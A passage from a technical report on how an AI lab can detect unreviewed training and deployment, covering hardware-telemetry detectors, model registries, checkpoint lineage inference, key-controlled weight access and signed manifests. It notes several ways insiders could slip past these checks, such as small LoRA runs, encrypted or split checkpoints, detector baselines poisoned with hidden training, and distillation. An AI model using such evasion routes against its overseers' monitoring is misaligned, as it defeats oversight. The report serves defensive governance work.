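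If the lab checks only its 500 largest jobs, the false alarms fall to about five a week. If all 10 undeclared runs are among those jobs, most alarms are real. But if eight of the 10 are small fine-tuning jobs, the lab never checks them.

To cover smaller jobs, the lab can compare the classifier's labels with what engineers declared. Most training in a lab is approved or exempt, so a training label matters only when the engineer declared something else. If 60,000 of the 100,000 jobs are declared training, which the launch check already covers, the classifier has to examine the other 40,000 and wrongly flags about 400. The lab can then look for a second, independent sign, such as a saved file as large as the model's weights. If 2% of the wrongly flagged jobs saved one, eight of them remain for reviewers. A LoRA run would escape this check because it needs to save only its small set of extra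 parameters.

Continuous monitoring raises the number of false alarms again. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip, which is too little data to estimate a rate. If one alarm per 8.8 hours were typical, 20,000 chips would produce about 380,000 false alarms a week. The lab would have to group alarms by job and ignore those that affect only a few of a job's chips.

### From treaty inspection to self-inspection

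Most of this research is for inspectors who may one day have to enforce an international treaty. They can't trust the operator's software, and the operator can't let them see its weights or data, so the proposals rely heavily on external probes, hashes and secure facilities. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) even look for signals that remain useful when both the chip and the computer that controls it may be compromised.

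Undeclared training is easier to detect when a lab inspects itself than when rival states inspect each other. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between an evader who owns the hardware and a cloud customer who controls only the software in their own jobs. A researcher at a lab is much like the cloud customer, provided that a separate team runs the machines. The lab can then use the chips' built-in counters instead of clamping probes onto thousands of cables. It can also train a classifier on its own job history and rerun suspicious jobs on the same hardware. When an alarm goes off, staff can read the code, see which model the job loaded and message the job's owner, whereas the same alarm between rival states could start a diplomatic dispute.

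Small runs remain hard to find. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for months. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that rough energy measurements may catch only large violations. But a lab's own policy can apply to a fine-tuning job that takes an afternoon.

The variety of a lab's work also makes detection harder. Kimpson's detector needs a recording of every permitted workload. When he left out the stage in which a model reads its prompts, the detector flagged all of that work. In a separate check, the detector used a reference recorded on one day and flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Keeping these recordings complete and current might be manageable for a cluster that serves a few models, but researchers run something new every day.

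The lab also has to be sure that its examples of normal work contain no hidden training. In one of Kimpson's tests, he added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, and the detector then missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so nobody would have seen that it was broken. If a lab takes its labels from the scheduler, an engineer who has been mislabelling jobs for months may have caused the detector to treat those jobs as normal. Kimpson recommends regularly checking that the detector still raises an alarm on known training that closely resembles permitted work.

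Even a perfect detector would show only that training took place. As Shavit points out, beneficial and harmful training need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. The lab has to match each detected run to an approval record to find out whether anyone reviewed it. Sensors in its own clusters also can't detect training on chips it rents elsewhere.

Unlike cloud customers, the staff who run the machines may be able to alter the counters, the job history and the detector itself. Like a treaty inspector, a lab checking on these staff needs measurements that the people under inspection can't change.

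## Model registries and the ancestry of checkpoints

Hardware sensors may reveal a training job, but people can copy, rename and further train the resulting checkpoint long after the job ends. To find out whether a review covers that checkpoint, a lab has to know where it came from. It can record this in a model registry, a database that lists models and checkpoints with their origin, tests and approval status. Most registries exist to help engineers find the right version of a model, so they need a few more fields to expose unreviewed work. Software has to fill in these fields, because an engineer who skips a review is unlikely to register the result by hand.

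### What an entry contains

Suppose that the invented model M7 has 100 billion parameters. The entry for the last checkpoint of its reinforcement learning run might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weights hash | Hash of all 100 billion parameters | Storage service |
| Parent hash | M7's last pretraining checkpoint | Training job |
| Operation | Reinforcement learning | Training job |
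| Data and code | Hashes of 40 sets of tasks and of the training code | Training job |
| Compute | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in this run, 1.05 × 10²⁵ in total | Compute ledger |
| Evaluations | Test results, each with the hash of the weights tested | Evaluation jobs |
| Approval | The approval record for run M7-RL | Review system |

The entry builds up as the work proceeds:

1. When the training job starts, it hashes the weights it has loaded. This gives the parent hash.
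2. The job hashes its data and code as it reads them.
3. When the job saves a checkpoint, the storage service hashes the new weights and checks that the job has sent an entry with the same hash. If no entry arrives, it alerts the team that runs the registry.
4. The compute ledger adds the FLOP.
5. Evaluation jobs and the review system add their results later.

The job has to compute the parent hash from the weights in memory because, as with the launch check, an engineer could declare a false parent. For the same reason, the job should write to the registry under its own account, which the engineer can't use. Nobody should be able to edit an entry afterwards. If a field is wrong, staff can add a correction beside it.

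Hashing the parameter values in a fixed order is better than hashing the file, because saving the same weights in another file format changes the file's hash, and the registry would then treat a harmless copy as a new model. M7's weights take up 200 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. A machine that hashes one gigabyte per second needs a little over three minutes to hash them, and 100 such machines that each hash their own part need about two seconds.

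A run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 30 days creates 720 registry entries. The lab will delete most of those checkpoints to free up storage, but it should keep the entries. Otherwise the record of a model's ancestors will have gaps.

### Which approvals pass from parent to child

The parent hashes link the entries into a graph, with an arrow from each parent to its children. Part of M7's family might look like this:

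```
M7 base
 ├─ reinforcement learning ──> M7-RL
 │                              ├─ quantisation ──> M7-RL-8bit
 │                              ├─ adapter A ─────> M7-RL + A
 │                              └─ distillation ──> M7-mini
 └─ fine-tuning on biology ──> M7-bio

M7-RL and M7-bio ─ merging ──> M7-mix
```

Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs faster. An adapter is a set of extra parameters, such as those trained by LoRA. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. M7-mix therefore has two parents, so the family forms a graph rather than a tree.

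The networking company Cisco has tried to standardise which of these links count, in a document it calls the Model Provenance Constitution. Two models are related only if a chain of derived weights connects them. The chain can include further training, distillation, quantisation, merging, exact copying or any sequence of these. Sharing an architecture, a tokenizer or training data isn't enough. Cisco wrote the document mainly for licensing and security questions, so a lab has to decide for itself when a safety approval carries over. One reasonable set of rules would be:

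| Operation | Does the parent's approval pass to the child? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or changing the file format | Yes | The parameter values are identical |
| Quantisation | Yes, after automatic tests | It rarely adds abilities but can change answers, including refusals |
| Fine-tuning | Only within limits that the reviewers set | New data can add abilities or remove refusals |
| Adding an adapter | Only for the exact pair of adapter and base model | The adapter may behave differently on another base model |
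| Merging | No, even if reviewers approved every parent | Nobody has tested the combination |
| Distillation | No | No reviewer has seen the new model |

These rules are stricter than OpenAI's, which usually exempt models derived from a parent below its "High" threshold. They require more reviews, so a lab might relax them for very small distilled models.

Restrictions should pass down more easily than approvals. If reviewers decide that M7-RL needs extra safeguards because of what it can do in biology, M7-mini and M7-mix may have the same abilities, so the registry should apply the same safeguards to both until someone tests them. If reviewers withdraw M7-RL's approval, every descendant whose approval relied on it loses approval too.

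Labs should separately review any checkpoint whose parents are uncertain. Cisco labels two models as unrelated when the evidence is ambiguous, because a wrong match can lead to a false accusation of breaking a licence. Inside a lab, a wrong match takes somebody an hour to check, while a missed match could leave a dangerous model unreviewed.

### Slow drift away from the reviewed model

Inheritance through fine-tuning can go wrong even if every update is within the limits. Suppose reviewers examine a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and the lab's policy requires a new review when cumulative compute has grown fourfold. (Anthropic's former trigger was also fourfold, though it used effective compute.) The lab then updates the model four times, and each update raises cumulative compute by half:

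| Model | Cumulative FLOP | Compared with its parent | Compared with the last reviewed ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed model | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | – | 1× |
| Update 1 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Update 2 | 2.25 × 10²⁵ | 1.5× | 2.25× |
| Update 3 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| Update 4 | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5× | 5.1× |

If the registry compares each model with its parent, the trigger never fires, no matter how many updates follow. Three updates of 3.9× each would take the model to 59 times the reviewed compute without an alert. If it compares each model with the last reviewed ancestor, the trigger fires at update 4.

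After *n* updates that each multiply compute by *g*, total compute is *gⁿ* times the reviewed model's. If each update adds 10%, the trigger fires at the fifteenth, because 1.1¹⁴ is about 3.8 and 1.1¹⁵ is about 4.2.

The "last reviewed ancestor" has to be a model that reviewers examined themselves. Updates 1 to 3 have valid but inherited approvals. If the registry compared each model with its nearest *approved* ancestor, it would compare update 4 with update 3, and the ratio would be 1.5 again.

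For a merged model, the registry should add up the compute of all the jobs in its ancestry, counting each job once. Suppose two teams start from the reviewed model, which took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and each add 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each team's model then has 2.6 times the reviewed model's compute, and merging the two gives a model with 4.2 times. Adding the two models' totals would give 5.2 times because it would count the shared ancestor twice.

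Compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed, since a short fine-tuning run on software exploits might matter more than a long one on customer support. The registry should therefore also list the training tasks and tools added since the last review. The lab can also rerun the reviewed ancestor's tests on each update to see whether scores have risen.

### What existing registries leave out

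MLflow, an open-source tool for managing machine learning work, includes a widely used model registry. The registry gives each model a name and numbered versions, and links each version to the run, notebook or logged model that produced it. This is a good start on lineage, but it connects a model to a job, not to a parent model. MLflow's overview of the registry doesn't mention a hash of the weights or the compute used.

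Users record approval in MLflow with a tag, a label they attach themselves, such as the documentation's example "validation_status:approved". Engineers can also give a version an alias such as "champion" and have production systems load whichever version has that alias. If someone moves the alias to another version, those systems start using different weights under the same name. A lab could also store parent hashes and compute totals in tags, but anyone with permission to change the tags could change the history.

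Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* describes a hosted version of MLflow's registry that adds central access control and auditing. These help establish who changed an entry, but a tag set by an authorised user may still be inaccurate.

Researchers at Intel designed Atlas to make such records verifiable (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025). Software running beside each training or data-processing job hashes the job's inputs and outputs. It then signs a record of the operation with a key generated inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator can't easily tamper with. Each new record includes the hashes of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. An append-only log stores all the records.

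Atlas is also meant to reveal when a required stage was skipped or ran out of order. If a lab defined its safety review as a stage, a missing review would break the chain. The lab would still have to add a running total of compute and rules for inheriting approval.

There is little evidence that Atlas works at scale. Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning a model that ranks search results and BERT, a small language model from 2018. The prototype slowed training by less than 8%. The researchers list better support for distributed training as future work and note that the prototype can't yet fully attest to what happens on GPUs, where a frontier lab does nearly all of its training.

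### Optional and compulsory registries

A registry's format matters less than the consequences of not filling it in. Hugging Face mostly lets uploaders decide what to document. Of the 1.92 million models that *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined, 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some of the models that didn't name a base model have none, but many surely do. Estimates differ on how many models have a model card, the site's main form of documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found one for 67% of models, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reported that over 60% had none. The two papers may have treated empty cards differently.

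Unlike Hugging Face, a lab can order people to fill in a form, but staff with deadlines tend to leave optional fields blank. The lab gets more complete records if its serving system accepts only a registry identifier, looks up the hash in that entry and loads the weights with that hash. An engineer then can't serve a model that has no entry, and will probably register it the same day. Commercial products already do some of this. Databricks says its model-serving product relies heavily on the registry for versioning, validation and governance.

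The serving system's dependence on the registry ensures only that an entry exists. The entry's accuracy depends on how much of it the software wrote, and the serving system still has to check the approval and its signature. The dependence also covers only models that go through that system. A researcher with read access to storage can load a checkpoint directly into a notebook and use it for weeks.

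Auditors can test for gaps in a registry the way they check a warehouse's stock. They pick checkpoints from storage and look for their registry entries, then pick entries and look for the checkpoints. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, argue that audits of a lab's systems are valuable because they test whether controls work in live operation. A registry would be an easy place to start such audits.

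### Finding checkpoints that have no entry

A lab doesn't have to rely on samples, since a program can search all of its storage:

1. The program reads the beginning of every file above a certain size. Common weight formats include a list of the names and shapes of the model's matrices, so the program can recognise a model even if somebody has renamed the file.
2. It hashes the parameter values and looks for the hash in the registry. A match means that the file is a copy of a registered checkpoint.
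3. If there is no match, it compares the weights with those of registered models to find the closest relatives.
4. It sends the result to the file's owner, or to the security team if the file has no clear owner.

The minimum file size in the first step needs to be low. A LoRA adapter for a model like M7 might have about 100 million parameters and take up 200 megabytes, a thousandth of the size of the full weights. A search that skipped everything under 10 gigabytes would miss it.

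Someone who wants to hide a checkpoint can encrypt it or split it into pieces. The program can't read an encrypted file, but it can flag large files in unknown formats. They can also delete the checkpoint before the next search, which is a reason for the storage service to check files as jobs write them. The search misses weights that exist only in the memory of running chips. Like the hardware sensors, it also misses rented machines.

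### Inferring a checkpoint's parents

A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, used this to rebuild family trees from the weights alone, by measuring the average distance between the weights of each pair of models. In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between the models on the tree.

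The distance between two models' weights is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. Horwitz and colleagues determined the order using kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a set of numbers contains more extreme values. They found that the kurtosis of a model's weights rises during pretraining and falls almost steadily during fine-tuning. When one fine-tuned model descends from another, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits both measures. The method can run in seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor, and accuracy fell by only 4% when the researchers set 90% of the weights to zero. It fails more often on families that mix LoRA with full fine-tuning.

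Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, had earlier posed a narrower problem, which was to pick a model's parent from a set of candidates. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test a suspected parent and child by constructing a third model:

*third model = starting weights + parent's weights − child's weights*

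The starting weights are those from which the parent's training began. If the child came from the parent, the third model should contain roughly what the child lost in fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues therefore run test inputs through all three models. A small trained network combines the responses of the child and the third model, and they check whether the result matches the parent's responses. On families of small image classifiers, real parents typically scored 0.83–0.88, grandparents 0.54–0.57 and great-grandparents 0.39–0.45, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. A lab could use such scores to spot a missing generation in its registry.

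Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares features of the weights that tend to survive fine-tuning, such as the geometry of the token embeddings. It scores whether two models share an origin but doesn't determine which came first. The kit's scan mode compares one model with a library of known fingerprints, which a lab could fill from its own registry. A lab may train the same design from scratch more than once, so it should probably skip the kit's first stage, which classifies models with identical architecture specifications as related, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

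Some methods don't need the weights, which would help if the suspicious model ran on a server that the lab couldn't search. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use the probability that a model assigns to given text. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's examples, and later generations inherit much of the increase. For a task with *k* example answers, they calculate:

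*gain from model f to model m = (1/k) × sum of (log-probability under m − log-probability under f)*

Suppose model X's average log-probability per token is 0.3 higher than the base model's on coding and unchanged on biology, while model Y's is 0.3 higher on coding and 0.4 higher on biology. The simplest explanation is that someone fine-tuned the base model on coding to make X, then fine-tuned X on biology to make Y. The gains also indicate that Y came from X, since training on biology raises the biology score and going from Y to X would lower it.

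*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) requires even less access, because it compares only the models' outputs. The method can detect whether two models are related but not which is the parent.

| Method | What it needs | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | Weights | More than 500 image models | 83–100% of links correct in groups of 105 models, and 79% in a tree of 121 |
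| Shang and colleagues | Weights, test prompts and examples of known families | 78 language models from two families | Recognised 97–99% of related pairs and wrongly linked 1–2% of others |
| Cisco | Weights | 111 pairs of models | 107 pairs classified correctly |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities of given text, and examples from every fine-tuning task | 25 trees of seven or nine models | 74% of parents correct when using the actual training examples |
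| *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* | Outputs for 3,000 prompts per model | Benchmark sets of language models | 90–95% of claimed links correct, and 80–90% of real links found |

The results aren't directly comparable, because finding the right parent among many models is harder than deciding whether two models are related. Random guessing would find 13–17% of parents in Ogawa and colleagues' trees. Cisco tested its own product and attributes all four errors to extreme restructuring of a model, such as distilling 12 layers down to four. But the published precision of 98.1% implies that one error was a false match between unrelated models, which restructuring wouldn't explain.

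If a lab uses Shang and colleagues' test to compare an unknown checkpoint with 5,000 registered checkpoints, an error rate of 1–2% would produce 50–100 false parents. The lab should therefore first narrow the list by architecture and weight distance. Its registry contains thousands of checkpoints with known parents, so it can measure the method's accuracy on its own models by hiding those parents and running the test.

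Tracing the ancestry of merged models is largely unsolved. Horwitz and colleagues assume that each model has a single parent, although they report a preliminary experiment on merges, and Ogawa and colleagues exclude merged models. Ogawa and colleagues also assume that no intermediate model is missing, but a lab looking for unregistered checkpoints can't assume that.

### Why distillation hides a model's origin

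Distillation largely defeats these methods because the student learns from the teacher's answers and doesn't have to inherit any of its weights. It can start from random weights and have a different size and architecture. The distance between the two models' weights is then meaningless, and if the matrices have different shapes, the subtraction in Shang and colleagues' test is impossible. Cisco describes its kit's errors on heavily restructured models as a fundamental limit of pairwise weight comparison.

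Comparing outputs is more promising, since a student imitates its teacher, but unrelated models can also give similar answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, adding prompts found more real links but also more false ones, because the test began to pick up resemblances between unrelated models. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) treats distillation as a separate problem. It proposes a method that examines the student's weights and can choose the most likely teacher from a list. The method doesn't need the teacher's weights or the training data.

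A lab has a better option, because it can observe the distillation as it happens. Generating a trillion tokens with M7 takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 160,000 chip-hours on the example chip at 35% utilisation, so the job will be prominent in the compute ledger. If the registry also records each dataset with the hash of the model that generated it, the graph links the teacher to the dataset and the dataset to the student.

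This fails if the training data comes from answers the lab already had. Employees and AI agents may use M7 for months, and the logs of that work are good material for training a smaller model. The ledger shows no separate generation job because the compute went to ordinary use. The lab can deal with this by storing the model's hash with every logged answer, so that the training job can copy those hashes into the smaller model's entry.

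## Controlling and recording access to model weights

A lab can control and log access to model weights, which covers checkpoints that staff load straight from storage without going through the registry. Fine-tuning, testing or serving an existing model requires loading its weights, so a log of every load also covers work missing from the scheduler's records, such as a job inside a long reservation or a model running in a notebook.

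RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect weights from theft, points out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor. It also notes that most uses don't require free access to the full weights. The know-how behind a model is harder to control. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), it is spread across code, documents and people, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

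Two kinds of training don't read existing weights: distillation from answers the lab has already logged, and pretraining, which starts from random weights. A large pretraining run is hard to keep out of the compute ledger, though, and it needs somewhere to save its checkpoints.

### How a job gets the key

The usual method is to encrypt the weights and have a separate key service decide who can decrypt them. Adding a check of the model's review status gives a process like this:

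1. When a training job saves a checkpoint, the storage service generates a new key and encrypts the weights with it. The key service then encrypts that key with a master key that never leaves its own hardware.
2. A job that wants to load the checkpoint asks the key service for the key. To prove its identity, it presents a short-lived signed token from the scheduler, which names the job, its account and its cluster.
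3. The key service checks the token, looks up the checkpoint's status in the registry and checks whether an approval record covers this use.
4. For the most sensitive models, the service also requires an attestation, in which the machine's hardware signs a hash of the software it is running. The service compares the hash with a list of approved software.
5. The service writes a log entry, then sends the key in a form that only that machine can decrypt.

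Suppose that M7-bio, the invented model that a team fine-tuned on biology papers, is marked "research only", and a job on the cluster that runs the company's internal assistant requests the key to the model's weights. The service can refuse, or it can release the key and alert a reviewer. A lab would probably start with alerts to learn how many legitimate jobs would break if the service refused such requests. Decryption takes little compute, since one processor core can decrypt M7's 200 gigabytes in a couple of minutes.

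The lab needs a separate encryption key for each checkpoint. Many storage systems encrypt everything by default and decrypt it automatically for any authorised reader. That protects against stolen disks, but if one key covers a whole folder, the lab can't tell from the key log which model a job used.

Logging key requests also works better than logging file reads. When 500 servers start, one may fetch the encrypted weights from storage and pass them to the others, so the storage log records a single read, but each server still has to request the key.

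In the last step, the service can send the key only after it has successfully written the log entry, so that a logging failure blocks the read. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of that report, describes a control that did not block use when logging stopped. For eleven months, a setting that switched off Anthropic's biology filters for some contractors also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught.

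After the key service releases a key, the weights sit unencrypted in the memory of the machine that loaded them, unless the hardware protects data in use. A job can then send them over the network to another job, as reinforcement learning runs routinely do, without a second key request. Attestation helps if the approved software sends weights only to machines on the same run.

### Second approvers and expiry times

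An engineer sometimes needs to read weights directly, for example to find out why a model's outputs have become garbled. Anthropic described its procedure for this in its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it applies to its models. The employee authenticates with a physical security key and writes a justification, and a second person has to authorise the request at the time, so a thief can't get the weights by taking over one employee's account. The permission expires automatically.

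Two-person authorisation doesn't suit automated jobs, because a run that crashes overnight has to reload its checkpoint immediately, without waiting for two people to approve the reload. The lab can instead tie the job's access to the run's approval record, so that access ends when the approval does.

Expiry stops new reads but doesn't affect weights that a server has already loaded. If reviewers withdraw a model's approval at noon, a server that loaded it at 11 could keep running it for weeks. To prevent this, the lab can make each server renew its permission every hour and shut the model down if the key service denies the renewal. As with the launch check, the lab needs a rule for outages. A grace period of a few hours would keep a short outage from taking down every model in the company.

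### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing bandwidth makes it slower to copy a checkpoint to a rented machine, where the lab's sensors and launch checks don't apply, and makes the copying easier to spot:

*time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate*

M7's weights take up 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹² bits. Copying them out at 10 megabits per second takes about 44 hours, which gives a security team time to notice. Storing the weights in 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers cuts the time to 11 hours. Copying out a 200-megabyte LoRA adapter would take under three minutes, and the adapter would work on any copy of the base model that was already outside the lab.

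The limit also has to leave room for normal traffic. If 1,000 chips each write 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, they send out 64 megabits a second. Someone who could use all of that capacity could copy M7 in seven hours. A research cluster sends out much less, so its limit can be lower.

Anthropic called its bandwidth controls "preliminary" in 2025 and hoped eventually to set limits low enough that an attacker who had broken into its systems would struggle to remove the weights undetected. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems. A lab looking for unreviewed work could use the same information to find forgotten connections to outside machines.

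### Reads that suggest an unreviewed use

The key log becomes a detection tool when the lab compares each entry with the model's status and approvals. Some invented examples:

| What the lab observes | Status or approval | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The internal assistant's servers load M7-bio | Research only | Staff are using an unreviewed model |
| An evaluation job keeps M7-RL loaded for 16 days | Approved for testing | Testing has turned into everyday use |
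| A "data processing" job loads M7-RL and saves new weights | No approval for further training | Mislabelled fine-tuning |
| A server loads M7-RL with adapter A | Approval covers M7-RL alone | Unreviewed combination |
| An employee reads all of M7's weights and saves a large file elsewhere | Valid temporary permission | A copy whose later use won't appear in the log |
| Employees get answers from a model that no server has requested a key for | Unknown | The weights came from an unlogged copy |

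The first case is the easiest to catch because a "research only" model should never be on a serving cluster. The lab can check for this without a classifier or a threshold, so false alarms come mostly from registry entries that are wrong or out of date. If 2,000 jobs load weights each day and 1% of them use a model with an outdated status, the lab gets 20 false alarms a day. Resolving each one also corrects the registry.

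The key log doesn't show whether a job saved new weights, so the lab has to match it with the storage records by job identifier. The log does give the date of first use, which annawang's proposed waiting period depends on.

Like a hash, though, the key log doesn't distinguish testing from office work. An engineer can label a job as an evaluation, load the model on a testing cluster and give forty colleagues a link to chat with it, and the log will show only one permitted read. To find the colleagues, the lab has to look at who is sending requests to the model. The log has the same limitation with outsiders. In April 2026, according to rud.is, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors obtained a key to the company's model interface, through which they could reach models including the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They never accessed the weights, so a weight log would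 have shown nothing unusual.

### The pressure for standing access

Researchers have good reasons to dislike these controls. If 300 of them each request weights twice a day and each request takes an approver five minutes, approvers spend 50 hours a day on requests, and researchers also lose time waiting. As with launch approvals, that load would make approvers careless, and managers would be tempted to give whole teams permanent access.

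A better approach is to reduce the number of people who need the weights. Most staff only need a model's answers, and many experiments on its internal activity can run through an interface that returns measurements. RAND calls interfaces designed to prevent copying "copy-resistant", and its recommendations include rules on which interfaces are permitted. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to end persistent high-privilege access to weights and to give researchers "user-friendly tooling" that worked without it. Some engineers will still need direct access, including those who write the code that loads and trains the model.

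Labs have tightened control over weights gradually. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but that labs would probably move them into data centres. Anthropic's 2025 report listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as future work, but did not include a count of them.

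Isolating the weights on a network with no outside connection would slow researchers down much more. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some inference systems in isolation soon. It hasn't published the measurements.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

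Anthropic's 2025 report covered a selection of more than 100 new security controls. Its February 2026 risk report listed ten notable ones and gave more detail on some. For example, users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and technical rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. The August 2026 report lists the same ten, according to rud.is, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and didn't identify which.

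OpenAI gives a shorter, non-exhaustive list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*:

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Could it reveal an unreviewed use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Yes | In storage and in transit | Only if key requests identify the model |
| Second approver | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the approver checks the review status |
| Automatic expiry | Yes | Not listed | No, but it limits how long one can last |
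| Logging | Central logs with automated anomaly detection | "Detailed logging" and continuous monitoring | Yes, if someone compares the logs with approvals |
| Outgoing data | Bandwidth limits | Restricted by default when models run | Only if the weights leave |

OpenAI also limits who can use unreleased models through an interface, and how fast they can use them. It says only that this access "may be monitored and logged".

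Neither company lists a check that a model has passed its safety review before its weights are released. The nearest item, in Anthropic's 2025 report, is a requirement that outside partners hosting its models have "access approval controls for model deployments". This could mean a safety check or just sign-off from the security team. The companies may do more than they publish, since both have reasons to keep security details private.

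### Why anti-theft controls can miss authorised staff

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report, which has become the standard reference on weight security. The report identified 38 ways to attack a lab's weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a lab could withstand. A lab at SL1 can stop amateurs, one at SL3 can stop criminal syndicates and insider threats, and one at SL5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first set of requirements for the highest level. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections do not cover state attackers with new, sophisticated methods, and the company says that no frontier developer can currently stop them.

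RAND's security level (SL) scale measures protection against theft, copying and imitation. It does not cover misuse of legitimate interfaces, so a lab could reach SL5 while its own staff regularly used an unreviewed model.

These threat models also cover the wrong insiders for detecting unreviewed runs and deployments. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, whom it defines as people without access to the systems that process weights. Anyone who has access, or can request it temporarily, counts as "sophisticated" and is out of scope. An engineer who fine-tunes a checkpoint without a review almost certainly has access to it already. Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

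Security alarms are set to detect signs of an intruder, such as an unknown device, a strange location or a burst of outgoing data. An unreviewed use usually has none of these, because an employee loads the model on a company machine during working hours and the weights never leave the cluster. Even if an alarm goes off, a security analyst will probably message the employee to ask whether it was them, and close the case when they say yes.

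The lab can adapt the same system with little new technology. On the request form, the requester can select the intended use from a fixed list, and the second approver can see the model's review status. The approver should come from outside the requester's team, because a colleague with the same deadline is likely to agree. Mismatches between intended use and review status should go to the staff who run the safety reviews, who would ask for the approval record rather than the requester's name.

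## Signature checks before a model is served

The key log records which checkpoint a server loads, but not whether the files are intact, which tests the model passed or what will run alongside it. A lab can check these things by having its serving system verify digital signatures before it loads anything. Suppose M7-RL, the invented model, has finished reinforcement learning, and the lab wants to use it in a coding assistant for its own staff.

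### From checkpoint to signed manifest

M7-RL's folder contains 40 weight files of 5 gigabytes each, a configuration file and a tokenizer. A program hashes each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. The hash of the manifest identifies the whole folder, because a change to any file changes the manifest.

A manifest covers the files exactly as the server will read them, while the registry's hash covers the parameter values. A copy of M7-RL in another file format therefore needs a new manifest and a new signature. The registry entry should list both the parameter hash and the manifest hash.

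The training system then signs the manifest. The main open format for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS keeps the signature in a separate file, works with any type of model, and accepts a company's existing signing keys. OMS also works with Sigstore, an open-source signing service, so signers don't have to guard a long-lived key. The signer, which can be an automated job, proves its identity and receives a short-lived certificate. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service also logs the signature, so an insider who signs something improper leaves a trace. A lab can run a private copy of Sigstore to keep unreleased models out of the public log.

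Google (2025) recommends checking the signature before every use of the model, including as the starting point for more training, and notes that the signature's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A valid signature doesn't show that anyone reviewed the model, because the training system signs every checkpoint it saves, including unapproved ones.

Hashing a 2-terabyte model at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes, which is a long wait if a service is down. If 64 workers each hash their own part, it takes about 31 seconds, but only if the storage can deliver 64 gigabytes a second in total. Schrock (2025), in *add shard benchmark experiment*, timed the OMS software at about 32 minutes on Llama 3.1 405B, a 2.2-terabyte model from Meta. Hashing in pieces of 2 gigabytes instead of 1 megabyte cut the manifest from about 700 megabytes to half a megabyte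 but saved little time, because the disk couldn't supply data any faster. The server has to read the weights anyway, so the approach that adds the least time is to hash them while loading, with each machine checking only the pieces it needs.

### Attaching test results and the release decision

The serving system also needs evidence about tests and reviews. In-toto is an open format for this evidence. Each signed in-toto statement has a subject, identified by its hash, and a predicate, which holds the claim. A related standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), covers claims about how software was built. The developer ralphbean points out that model signatures, SLSA records and lists of a model's components can all be in-toto statements. An OMS signature is already an in-toto statement wrapped in two further layers, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with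 Sigstore* describes.

M7-RL might have four statements, all with the hash of its manifest as their subject:

| Statement | Signer | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model signature | Training system | These are the files that the run saved |
| Provenance | Training system | The parent checkpoint, code and data |
| Test results | Evaluation system | The tests and their scores |
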